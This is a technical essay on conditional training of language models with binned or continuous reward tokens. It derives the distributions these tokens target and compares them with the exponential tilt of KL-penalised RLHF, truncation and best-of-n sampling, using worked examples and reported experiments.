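# Binned and continuous reward tokens in language-model training, and the target distributions they define

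## Quality labels and reward maximisation with a KL penalty

Conditional training teaches a language model to write text of a requested quality. Before training, a scorer (a classifier, a reward model, or another language model acting as judge) rates every text in the training set, and a program puts each rating in front of its text as a short label, called a reward token. The label can name a bin, such as "top fifth", or give a number, such as "4.7". The model then trains in the ordinary way, by predicting each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it, including the label. To get good text, the user writes the label for good text and lets the model continue.

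Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the better-known way to achieve the same goal. Developers train an already fluent model to produce high-scoring samples, with a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. The exact solution is an exponential tilt of the original distribution, in which each text's original probability is multiplied by exp(score/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, and the results are renormalised.

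A perfectly trained conditional model also samples from a definite distribution, which depends on what the reward tokens record. Bins cut away the low-scoring text if the labels are free of noise, but continuous scores tilt the distribution only under further conditions. A common account leaves out these conditions, which would make a continuous token a low-compute substitute for RLHF. Two short derivations, one for each kind of training, show why the further conditions are needed.

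### Conditional training in practice

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, gave the method a form that later work builds on. They split each training document into segments (sentences for prose, lines for code) and scored every segment with a reward function. They put a "good" token before each segment that scored at or above a threshold t, and a "bad" token before every other segment. They then trained the model on the result with plain next-token prediction, and started each sample with the "good" token. Labelling individual segments worked substantially better for them than labelling whole documents.

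Labelling bad text is harder than deleting it, but it lets the model learn facts and grammar from passages whose tone nobody wants it to copy. The experiments used small models, with 124 million parameters, on three tasks: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal information, and following a style guide for Python code. On the first task, the average toxicity score of the samples was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. The same classifier labelled the training data and graded the samples, so the drop is good evidence that the model follows the token but weaker evidence about what a human reader would find offensive.

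The idea is older than language-model pretraining with feedback. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 2017 work that conditioned text generation on explicit attributes. The paper then follows it through CTRL (2019), whose control codes came from sources such as web addresses and forum names, to MeCo, which puts metadata in front of pretraining documents. In a parallel line of work in reinforcement learning, researchers train a model to predict actions from the reward that followed them, then condition it on a high reward.

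In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply the method to much larger models, with 7.5 to 12 billion parameters. A judge model scores each document for writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency. The overall score, from 1 to 5, becomes one of five labels from "low" to "high". When the researchers trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch and labelled only the mathematics and code in its corpus, it averaged 48.7 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for the same training without labels. That is a large gain, but we can learn little from a benchmark average about the distribution of text the model produces when given a label.

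### What a perfect model samples after a label

Let $p_0(x)$ be the base distribution, which is the distribution of training text without regard to labels, and let $p(c \mid x)$ be the probability that text $x$ receives label $c$. This probability is 0 or 1 if a fixed rule assigns the labels, and lies in between if a rater labels the same text inconsistently. A labelled training set is then a large sample of pairs $(x, c)$, where each pair appears with frequency $p_0(x)\,p(c \mid x)$.

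The training loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next. It is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies of the next token, given everything before it. Multiply those frequencies along a text that follows the label $c$, and the product is the frequency of that text among all texts with the label. Bayes' rule expresses this as

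$$p(x \mid c) = \frac{p_0(x)\, p(c \mid x)}{p(c)} .$$

The denominator is the share of all training text that carries the label. It is the same for every $x$, so it only rescales the distribution. The model therefore samples from the base distribution reweighted by $p(c \mid x)$, and whoever writes the labelling rule chooses the target distribution. With a prompt, the formula is the same except that every probability is conditional on the prompt.

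*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) applies the same conditioning to reinforcement learning, where the label is "this attempt succeeded". It defines the success-conditioned policy by Bayes' rule and notes that this policy minimises next-action prediction loss on the successful attempts. In general, attempts succeed partly because of the chance outcomes of actions, which a policy can't reproduce by imitating the actions. In text generation, appending a token to a text has only one possible outcome, so sampling token by token from the conditional frequencies gives exactly $p(x \mid c)$ for whole texts.

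Russo also gives an example in which the reweighting is small. A policy picks equally often between two options that succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505. After conditioning on success, it picks them with those same probabilities, 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always picking the second option would raise it to 0.505. The change is small because conditioning reweights each option in proportion to how often it receives the success label, and the two options receive it almost equally often.

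Suppose that the label depends on the text only through its score $r(x)$, as a bin or a printed number does. Then $p(c \mid x)$ is the same for any two texts with equal scores, so they keep the relative frequencies they had in the base distribution. A reward token therefore changes only the total probability of each score level.

The labelled distributions also average back to the base distribution when each is weighted by $p(c)$, because the probabilities of all the labels for a given text add up to one. Adding labels therefore doesn't by itself improve the average quality of samples. Cui and colleagues found a result consistent with this when they continued training an existing model on labelled mathematics and code. When they sampled without a label, accuracy was close to that of a model with ordinary training, and it improved only when they used a label to request high quality.

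A quality label lets the user set the quality of the text instead of leaving the model to infer it from the prompt. Castillo and colleagues consider a corpus that mixes Wikipedia with Reddit. A model without labels must infer from the preceding text which source it is continuing, and its prediction is an average over the two, weighted by their inferred probabilities. A few Reddit-like sentences in the prompt shift the weights towards Reddit. A model that receives the source as an input does not need to infer it. Castillo and colleagues also show that the label lowers the best achievable training loss by the mutual information between label and text given the context, which is the information the label adds about the text beyond what the context provides. When this is small, training puts little pressure on the model to use the label.

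### The penalised objective and its optimum

Reward maximisation instead treats the model as a policy $\pi$, a distribution over texts, and trains it to maximise its average score. On its own, this objective is a poor one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that its optimum puts all probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the score captures human preferences perfectly and exploration is unlimited. If several texts share the top score, any division of probability among them is optimal.

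The usual remedy is to charge for distance from the base distribution, and the usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{p_0(x)} .$$

The KL divergence of $\pi$ from $p_0$ is the average of $\log(\pi(x)/p_0(x))$ over samples $x$ from $\pi$, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is never negative, because $\log u \le u - 1$ with $u = p_0(x)/\pi(x)$, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is not symmetric. Suppose a prompt has six possible replies, equally likely under the base distribution $p_0$, and the policy $\pi$ always gives the sixth. The divergence of $\pi$ from $p_0$ is $\log 6 \approx 1.79$ nats, but the divergence of $p_0$ from $\pi$ is infinite, because $p_0$ produces five replies that $\pi$ never does.

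The KL-regularised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_0), \qquad \beta > 0 .$$

The weight $\beta$ is a price, the number of score points that one nat of departure costs. To find the best policy, write both terms as a single average over $\pi$ and pull out $-\beta$:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_x \pi(x) \left[ \log \frac{\pi(x)}{p_0(x)} - \frac{r(x)}{\beta} \right] = -\beta \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}} .$$

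The sum on the right looks like a KL divergence, but the denominator isn't yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to one. Dividing by its total repairs that. Define

$$Z = \sum_x p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad p_\beta(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z} ,$$

and replace the denominator with $Z\,p_\beta(x)$. The constant $Z$ comes out of the logarithm, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_\beta) .$$

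Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is zero when $\pi = p_\beta$ and negative otherwise. The exponential tilt $p_\beta$ is therefore the unique optimum, with value $\beta \log Z$, and any other policy falls short of that value by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the tilt. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the identity in this form and concludes that when the model can't represent the tilt exactly, maximising the objective means finding the representable policy with the smallest KL divergence from it. The identity can also be used to compare any policy with the optimum, including one trained with reward tokens and no reinforcement learning.

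The only technical condition is that $Z$ is finite. It is finite if the score is bounded or the set of texts is finite, but may be infinite for small $\beta$ if the score has no upper limit.

The strength of the tilt is $\lambda = 1/\beta$. Each extra point of score, anywhere on the scale, multiplies a text's odds against another text by $e^{\lambda}$. Adding a constant to every score leaves the distribution unchanged, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Any text that had nonzero probability before the tilt still has it afterwards, however low its score.

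The tilt is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, which not everyone uses. Dymetman cites work from 2025 that drops the KL penalty when training on long chains of reasoning, on the grounds that it is too conservative there. Even in RLHF with the penalty, a training run may stop well short of the optimum. The tilt is still the right comparison for reward tokens because it is the target that the penalised objective defines, whether or not a given run reaches it.

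The two kinds of training also penalise different errors. Reward maximisation reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_\beta)$, which penalises the policy for producing text that is improbable under the target. Next-token prediction after a label reduces $\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot \mid c) \,\|\, \pi)$, which penalises the policy for missing text that is probable under the target. Each divergence is zero only at its target, so two perfectly trained models with the same target would be identical, but imperfectly trained ones could err in different directions.

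### The cheapest way to a given mean score

The same optimum answers a question with no $\beta$ in it. Take the tilt $p_\beta$ and any other distribution $q$ with the same mean score. The tilt has the higher value of $J$. Since the mean scores are equal they cancel, and what remains is that $q$ has the larger KL divergence from the base distribution. So among all distributions with a given mean score, the tilt is the closest to $p_0$. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives this along with an exact account of the excess:

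$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\beta) + \mathrm{KL}(p_\beta \,\|\, p_0) .$$

This form is more convenient for judging reward tokens because a token has no associated $\beta$. One can measure the mean score the token produces, find the tilt with the same mean, and calculate how much larger the token's KL divergence is, in nats.

For example, if the six replies have scores of 1 to 6, the base distribution has a mean score of 3.5. The tilt with a mean of 4.5 gives each reply a weight of $e^{\lambda r}$, where $\lambda$ has to be found numerically. It is about 0.371, which corresponds to $\beta \approx 2.69$.

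| Score of reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Exponential tilt | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

Each reply is about 1.45 times as likely as the one below it. The worst reply still appears about once in eighteen samples. The divergence from the base is $\lambda \times 4.5 - \log Z \approx 1.670 - 1.492 = 0.178$ nats.

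The physicist E. T. Jaynes posed the same calculation in lectures at Brandeis in 1962, as a problem about a die whose average over many throws was 4.5 instead of 3.5. *Introduction to Logical Entropy and its Relationship to Shannon Entropy* (2021) gives his solution with the same constant, $\log 1.4493 = 0.37108$. *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (2014) recounts the considerable criticism of Jaynes's answer, which concerned what one should believe about a die given only its average. That criticism doesn't apply to the six replies, because the tilt there is the solution of a stated optimisation problem, not an inference.

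The work on logical entropy gives a second solution to the die problem, which is a useful comparison for the tilt. Its probabilities increase linearly with the score: 0.024, 0.081, 0.138, 0.195, 0.252 and 0.310. This distribution also has a mean of 4.5, and of all distributions with that mean, it is the closest to uniform in Euclidean distance. Its KL divergence from uniform is 0.196 nats, about a tenth more than the tilt's. The comparison below includes both distributions and some cruder policies, all evaluated at $\beta \approx 2.69$.

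| Policy | Mean score | KL from base (nats) | Objective | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 3.5 | 0 | 3.50 | 0.52 |
| Exponential tilt | 4.5 | 0.178 | 4.02 | 0 |
| Straight-line weights | 4.5 | 0.196 | 3.97 | 0.05 |
| Replies 4 and 5 only, equally often | 4.5 | 1.099 | 1.54 | 2.48 |
| Reply 6 always | 6.0 | 1.792 | 1.17 | 2.85 |

The last row is the policy that maximises reward without the KL penalty. With the penalty at this strength, it is the worst policy in the table, worse than leaving the model unchanged. The middle three rows have the same mean score but very different KL penalties. A policy that produces only the fourth and fifth replies loses most of the base distribution's variety, including its best reply, with no gain in mean score. The straight-line weights differ from the tilt but come within 0.05 points of its value, so showing that a label leads to a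 different distribution doesn't establish that the difference matters.

### The tilt as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley noticed that the formula for the tilt has the form of Bayes' rule. The base model $p_0$ is the prior, the factor $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $Z$ normalises. Their appendix derives the tilt as a posterior by introducing a yes-or-no variable, called optimality, which is "yes" for a text $x$ with probability $e^{r(x)}$. Conditioning the prior on "yes" gives the tilt with $\beta = 1$. The scores can't be positive if $e^{r(x)}$ is to be a probability, but this restricts little, since subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the tilt. Dividing the scores by $\beta$ first gives the tilt for other values of $\beta$.

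On this view, the KL penalty turns reward maximisation into an approximation of a fixed target distribution, so it is more than a patch on reinforcement learning. The authors also doubt that reinforcement learning is a good framework for fine-tuning language models at all. A more modest benefit of the view is that it separates the choice of target distribution from the choice of algorithm used to approximate it. Most questions about bins and continuous scores concern the choice of target distribution.

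The paper also lists a finding that the Bayesian view leaves unexplained. RLHF experiments in 2022 found that the average reward during training grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The formula implies such a relation for small tilts. If the scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ in the base distribution, a small $\lambda$ raises the mean by about $\lambda\sigma^2$ and gives a KL divergence of about $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$ nats, so the gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. For the six replies, this predicts a gain of 1.02 points at 0.178 nats, and the true gain is 1. The relation makes the finding unsurprising but doesn't fully explain it, because the model needn't be an exact tilt of the base distribution at every point in training.

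Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, extends the Bayesian reading to conditional training. A model that writes after a "good" token approximates the posterior proportional to $p_0(x)\,p(\text{good} \mid x)$, so the thesis treats RLHF and conditional training as two ways of conditioning a language model on human preferences. That is correct, but the common account of bins and tilts can go wrong here, because the two posteriors share a prior and may still differ in their evidence. In conditional training, $p(\text{good} \mid x)$ is a fact about the labelling, and one could estimate it by labelling the same text many times. The optimality variable in RLHF is generally unobserved, and its probability is chosen to be $e^{r(x)}$ so that the posterior equals the tilt.

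The two sometimes coincide. In an example from Korbak, Perez and Buckley, the score of a text is the logarithm of the probability that it is inoffensive. "Optimal" then means "inoffensive", and the tilt at $\beta = 1$ is the base model conditioned on an ordinary property of text. But scores, such as a judge's rating of 4 out of 5 for a document, are not usually log probabilities.

Because of this mismatch, Zhou and Levine (2026) have to change the sampling procedure to reach the exponential tilt in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*. They start from policies trained on continuous scores for simulated control tasks, and requesting one exact score from such a policy favours actions with scores near it over better actions.

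Both kinds of training thus target the base distribution multiplied by a weight that depends on the score. For reward maximisation with a KL penalty, the weight is $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. For a reward token, it is $p(c \mid x)$, whose shape the labelling rule determines. Which labelling rules make $p(c \mid x)$ proportional to $e^{r(x)/\beta}$, and what does the model sample under other rules?

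## What a quality-bin token defines

The simplest labelling rule is a threshold: texts whose score $r(x)$ is at least $t$ get the label "top", and all others get a different label. If the labels are free of noise, $p(\text{top} \mid x)$ is 1 for texts that reach the threshold and 0 for texts that don't. The denominator in Bayes' rule is the top share $q$, the fraction of base text that scores at least $t$. A perfectly trained model therefore samples from

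$$p_{\text{top}}(x) = \begin{cases} p_0(x)/q & \text{if } r(x) \ge t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is the base distribution with everything below $t$ removed and the rest scaled up by one common factor. If the base model writes a passable answer forty times as often as a brilliant one, and both score above $t$, the ratio is still forty to one after the "top" token. The exponential weight $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ would lower that ratio because it keeps growing with the score.

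### How far truncation moves the model

Every text that the truncated model can produce is $1/q$ times as likely as before. The logarithm of that ratio is the same for all of them, so its average is simply

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{top}} \,\|\, p_0) = \log \frac{1}{q} .$$

The KL divergence from the training distribution is 0.69 nats for a token marking the top half of the text, 1.61 for the top fifth, 2.30 for the top tenth and 4.61 for the top hundredth. It depends only on the share of text above the threshold, not on the scores themselves.

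The factor $1/q$ is also a ceiling. For any label, noisy or not, Bayes' rule gives $p(x \mid c)/p_0(x) = p(c \mid x)/p(c)$, and the numerator can't exceed 1. A label that sits on a tenth of all text can't make any text more than ten times likelier. Truncation pushes every text above the threshold right up to this ceiling, which makes it the best policy that respects the ceiling. To see why, take any policy $\pi$ with $\pi(x) \le p_0(x)/q$ for every text. Then

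$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{top}}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \sum_x \big(p_{\text{top}}(x) - \pi(x)\big)\big(r(x) - t\big) \ge 0 .$$

Subtracting $t$ doesn't change the sum, because both distributions sum to one. The two brackets are both nonnegative above the threshold and both nonpositive below it, so every term in the sum is nonnegative. Truncation thus gives the highest mean score for a given limit on how much more likely any single text can become, just as the tilt gives the highest mean score for a given KL divergence. There is little reason to limit single texts if the scores are exactly right, but doing so has some appeal if a few scores are badly wrong.

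Truncation is also the gentlest way to rule out low scores altogether. Let $\pi$ be any policy that produces only texts at or above $t$. On those texts $p_0(x) = q\,p_{\text{top}}(x)$, and substituting this into the KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_0) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{top}}) + \log\frac{1}{q} .$$

The first term on the right is zero only when $\pi = p_{\text{top}}$, so every other policy that stays above the threshold is further from the base distribution. Dymetman proves this for texts that pass or fail a check, and calls the resulting distribution the I-projection of the base model, a term from Imre Csiszár's 1975 work. Truncation therefore stays closest to the base distribution among policies that never fall below $t$, but a policy that is allowed to fall below $t$ can reach the same average reward while staying closer still.

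### Middle bins

The same algebra applies to a token that covers a middle range of scores. If the bin holds a share $s$ of base text, the model samples the base distribution $p_0$ restricted to that bin. This distribution has a KL divergence of $\log(1/s)$ nats from $p_0$, the smallest possible for any distribution that stays in the bin, and it makes no text more than $1/s$ times as likely as before.

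No tilt of the score resembles a middle bin, because the weight $e^{\lambda r}$ is monotonic in $r$, while a middle bin excludes both ends of the scale. If the six equally likely replies with scores 1 to 6 are sorted into three bins of two, the middle token selects the replies that score 3 and 4. Their mean score is 3.5, the same as the base distribution's, but the KL divergence from the base distribution is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ nats. The tilt with a mean of 3.5 is the base distribution itself, so its divergence is zero. A user who wants average text, say to build a test set of mediocre essays, can ask for it with a middle token. A reward maximiser would need a different reward, one that is highest for replies in the middle bin.

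### Truncation as a limit of reward maximisation

Rewarding a text for landing in a bin is common practice in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer, such as a proof or a piece of code, and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A threshold turns any score into a reward of this kind. The exponential tilt then multiplies the odds of passing by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the relative probabilities among passing texts, and among failing texts, unchanged from the base distribution.

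For such rewards Dymetman gives closed formulas that graded scores don't allow. With $\lambda = 1/\beta$, base pass rate $q$ and pass rate $\mu$ after the tilt, they are

$$\mu = \frac{q\,e^{\lambda}}{1 - q + q\,e^{\lambda}}, \qquad \lambda = \log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \log\frac{1-q}{q}, \qquad \kappa = \mu\log\frac{\mu}{q} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-q},$$

where $\kappa$ is the KL divergence of the tilt from the base distribution. Suppose the base model passes the check one time in ten, and a developer wants it to pass nine times in ten. Both logarithms in the middle formula equal $\log 9$, so $\lambda \approx 4.4$ and $\beta \approx 0.23$. A base model that already passes half the time needs only $\lambda \approx 2.2$, and one that passes nine times in ten needs no tilt at all. Dymetman concludes that $\beta$ is an opaque setting and that developers would do better to state the pass rate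 they want.

The same opacity appears across a single model's prompts. At $\lambda \approx 4.4$, the tilt multiplies the odds of passing by 81. This raises the pass rate to 98.8 percent on a prompt where the base model succeeds half the time, but only to 45 percent on one where it succeeds one time in a hundred. A perfectly trained model with a noise-free "top" token would pass every time on both. The KL divergence from the base model under this truncation is 4.61 nats on the hard prompt and 0.69 nats on the easy one.

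In the example with a base pass rate of one in ten, $\kappa$ is 1.76 nats for the tilt to nine in ten and 2.30 nats for full truncation, so raising the pass rate from nine in ten to one accounts for nearly a quarter of the total. The derivative of $\kappa$ with respect to $\mu$ is $\lambda$, which grows without limit as $\mu$ approaches 1. At any fixed $\beta$ above zero, the optimum therefore keeps some failures, because removing them is not worth the added penalty.

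As $\beta$ falls to zero, that point moves towards a pass rate of 1 and the tilt approaches the truncated distribution. The total variation distance between them, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, equals the remaining failure rate, $1-\mu$. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{top}} \,\|\, p_\beta)$ equals $-\log\mu$. At a pass rate of nine in ten, these are 0.1 and about 0.105, and both go to zero as $\mu$ approaches 1. Even a vanishingly small penalty breaks the tie between all policies that always pass, and the unique optimum approaches the one that keeps the base model's variety.

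This does not hold for a graded score. Dymetman shows that if the score has a maximum, then as $\beta$ approaches zero the tilt converges to the base distribution restricted to texts with that maximum score. For the six replies, this limit puts all the probability on the sixth reply, with a KL divergence of 1.79 nats from the base distribution. No value of $\beta$ gives the distribution for a top-half token, which produces the fourth, fifth and sixth replies equally often. A bin token therefore approximates RLHF with a small KL penalty only if the reward is membership in the bin.

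### Why next-token training can aim at a truncated target

A reinforcement-learning run at some small $\beta$ targets a distribution near the truncated one. Training can't target the truncated distribution exactly by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{top}})$, the same direction of divergence that KL-regularised training already minimises for the tilt, because this divergence is infinite for every language model. A language model gives every possible next token some probability, so it also gives some probability to texts below the threshold, where $p_{\text{top}}$ is zero and the formula divides by zero. A model that fails half the time and one that fails once in a billion samples both have infinite divergence, so it can't be used to rank them.

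Training on labelled text uses the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{top}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages over texts that carry the "top" label. No text below the threshold enters the average, and the result is normally finite. Write $A$ for the set of texts at or above $t$, $\pi(A)$ for the probability that the model lands in it, and $\pi_A$ for the model restricted to $A$ and renormalised. Since $\pi(x) = \pi(A)\,\pi_A(x)$ for texts in $A$,

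$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{top}} \,\|\, \pi) = -\log \pi(A) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{top}} \,\|\, \pi_A) .$$

The formula has one term for probability that leaks below the threshold and another for wrong proportions above it. It is a limiting case of a result in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* by Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), who call the two terms leakage and shape. Their general version covers the α-divergences, which range from the forward KL used in next-token training (α near 0) to the reverse KL used in reinforcement learning (α near 1).

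They illustrate it with three possible outputs, and a checker accepts the first and third. The base model produces the outputs with probabilities 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, so the truncated target gives them probabilities 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The table compares three candidate models with that target and shows each model's forward KL split into its two parts.

| Model's probabilities | Leakage part | Shape part | Forward KL | Divergence at α = 0.99 |
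|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 (base) | 0.416 | 0 | 0.416 | 34.1 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.464 | 0.570 | 10.3 |
| 0.01, 0.10, 0.89 | 0.105 | 1.562 | 1.668 | 10.6 |

The unchanged base model ranks first by forward KL, although it fails a third of the time. Close to the reverse KL, leakage outweighs every other difference, so the base model ranks last by a wide margin and the two lopsided models are nearly tied. A model that can't represent the target exactly will therefore tend to leak if it learns from labelled text and to lose variety if it learns from rewards. Dymetman argues that the loss of variety gets worse as $\beta$ shrinks, and finds this effect in a toy model.

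Keeping variety does not imply forgetting less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that forward KL makes a model cover the target distribution, which may not include what the model knew before. Reinforcement learning can sometimes change one part of a model's behaviour without disturbing the rest. This is a further reason to label low-scoring text by quality instead of deleting it, even though training on the top bin alone targets the same truncated distribution.

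### Training a theorem prover on the truncated target

Kruszewski and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Their target for each theorem was the base model's distribution over proofs with the invalid ones filtered out, which is the truncated distribution with a pass/fail score. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, an established way to approach this target, draws proofs from the base model, discards the failures and trains on the rest by next-token prediction. They show that this minimises the forward KL to the truncated target, so it has the same target as a "top" token on the same proofs.

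Their own method draws proofs from the model in training instead. A failed proof earns a reward of −1. A valid proof $y$ earns

$$\left(\frac{p_{\text{top}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1 ,$$

which is large when the current model $\pi$ produces the proof less often than the target would. With α near 0, rare valid proofs earn a lot more than common ones, and the model has a reason to keep them. With α near 1, the exponent is close to zero, all valid proofs earn nearly the same, and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning on the pass rate. To calculate $p_{\text{top}}$ one needs the base model's pass rate on each theorem, which they estimated from four samples. Using 128 samples brought no clear advantage.

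The test used 200 theorems that the models had not trained on, with 256 attempts at each. The first column of figures is the average chance that one attempt succeeds, and the second is the share of theorems with at least one success. GRPO is a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Training | One attempt (%) | 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
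| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| Truncated target, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| Truncated target, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| Truncated target, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

GRPO without a penalty raised the success rate on single attempts by almost 15 points but lowered the rate with 256 attempts by 5.5 points, a net loss of 11 theorems out of 200 compared with the base model. For one theorem, all 16 proofs that Kruszewski and colleagues sampled from the GRPO model were identical. At α = 0.25, the model improved on the base model by both measures, but with 256 attempts it proved only four more theorems. The evidence covers one model and one kind of task, and the method was unstable at low α until the researchers capped the rewards.

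Every row is far below the target. The exact truncated distribution would prove any theorem within the base model's reach on the first attempt, so its first column would be at least 86.5. The GRPO run with β = 0.1 also fell far short of its own target. A reward of 1 at that β multiplies the odds of success by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so even a theorem that the base model proves once in a hundred attempts would have a pass rate of 99.6 percent under the exact tilt. If the penalty worked as in the formula, the truncated distribution and the tilt were practically the same target here. The differences between the rows come from how each method approached that target.

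Kruszewski and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and attribute the lost variety to the choice of divergence. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead blames the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty can only counteract. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability that the policy currently gives to the outcome. That diagnosis goes too far for exact optima, because with any KL penalty the optimum for a pass/fail reward keeps the base model's proportions among valid answers. It is harder to dismiss for actual training runs. The GRPO run that lost the most variety had no penalty, so its objective gave no more reward for producing a thousand different valid proofs than for repeating one, while the run with a penalty kept its coverage. I doubt that these experiments can separate the two explanations, and Kruszewski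 and colleagues leave open whether the divergence changes the best reachable model or only the path that training takes.

### The price of a flat top

With exact distributions, keeping only the replies with scores 3 to 6 gives a mean score of 4.5, the same as the tilt in the previous section's example. The truncated distribution's KL divergence from the base distribution is $\log(6/4) \approx 0.405$ nats, compared with 0.178 for the tilt.

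| Score of reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep scores 3 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.405 |
| Exponential tilt | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 0.178 |

The third reply scores below average, yet truncation raises its probability above the base value of 0.167. The tilt lowers it and gives more probability to the sixth reply. At $\beta \approx 2.69$, where this tilt is optimal, the truncated policy scores 3.41 on the penalised objective, below the base model's 3.50. Dropping only the worst reply moves the policy 0.182 nats from the base, about as far as the tilt does, but raises the mean score by only half a point, compared with a full point for the tilt.

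Six replies give only a coarse scale, so suppose instead that scores in the base distribution are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Truncating to the top share $q$ gives a mean of $\phi(t)/q$, where $\phi$ is the normal density and $t$ is the cutoff score. A tilt of strength $\lambda$ shifts the distribution up by $\lambda$, and its KL divergence from the base is $\lambda^2/2$ nats. A tilt with the same divergence as the truncation, $\log(1/q)$ nats, therefore has a mean of $\sqrt{2\log(1/q)}$.

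| Top share $q$ | KL of truncation (nats) | Mean after truncation | Mean of the tilt at equal KL | KL of the tilt at equal mean (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.40 | 1.79 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.75 | 2.15 | 1.54 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.67 | 3.03 | 3.55 |

At equal KL, the tilt gains a little under 0.4 standard deviations more than truncation in every row. This difference is nearly half of truncation's gain when the bin is the top half of the text and a seventh when it is the top hundredth, so the relative loss from truncation shrinks as the bin gets more selective.

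For normal scores, no policy can beat the tilt's column at the same KL. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that no policy within a KL budget of $K$ can raise the mean by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. The argument can be written in terms of the objective $J$ from the previous section. The maximum of $J$ is $\beta\log Z$, which is $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ for normal scores with mean 0, so no policy within the budget gains more than $\beta K + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. This holds for every $\beta$, and minimizing the bound over $\beta$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

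The two models' samples differ more than their averages suggest. After truncation to the top tenth, no text scores below 1.28, and only about one in 75 scores above 3. Under the tilt of equal KL, 19 percent of samples score below 1.28 and 20 percent score above 3. The truncated model is more consistent, but the tilted model has a higher average because it produces more very high-scoring texts. At a score of 3, the tilt multiplies a text's probability by about 62, while truncation multiplies it by at most 10. Which model is preferable depends on whether a bad sample does more harm than an excellent one does good, but the tilted model always does better under the KL-penalised objective.

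### Best-of-n sampling lies between the two

Instead of training further, developers often draw $n$ samples from the base model and keep the one with the highest score. This procedure, best-of-n, also reweights the base distribution by a function of the score. Let $u$ be the fraction of base text that scores below a given text. For the text to win, the other $n-1$ samples must all score lower, so its weight relative to the base is $n\,u^{n-1}$, as *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) state. The weight increases smoothly with the score, as in a tilt, but has a maximum of $n$, as in a truncation. Averaging its logarithm over the winning samples gives a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

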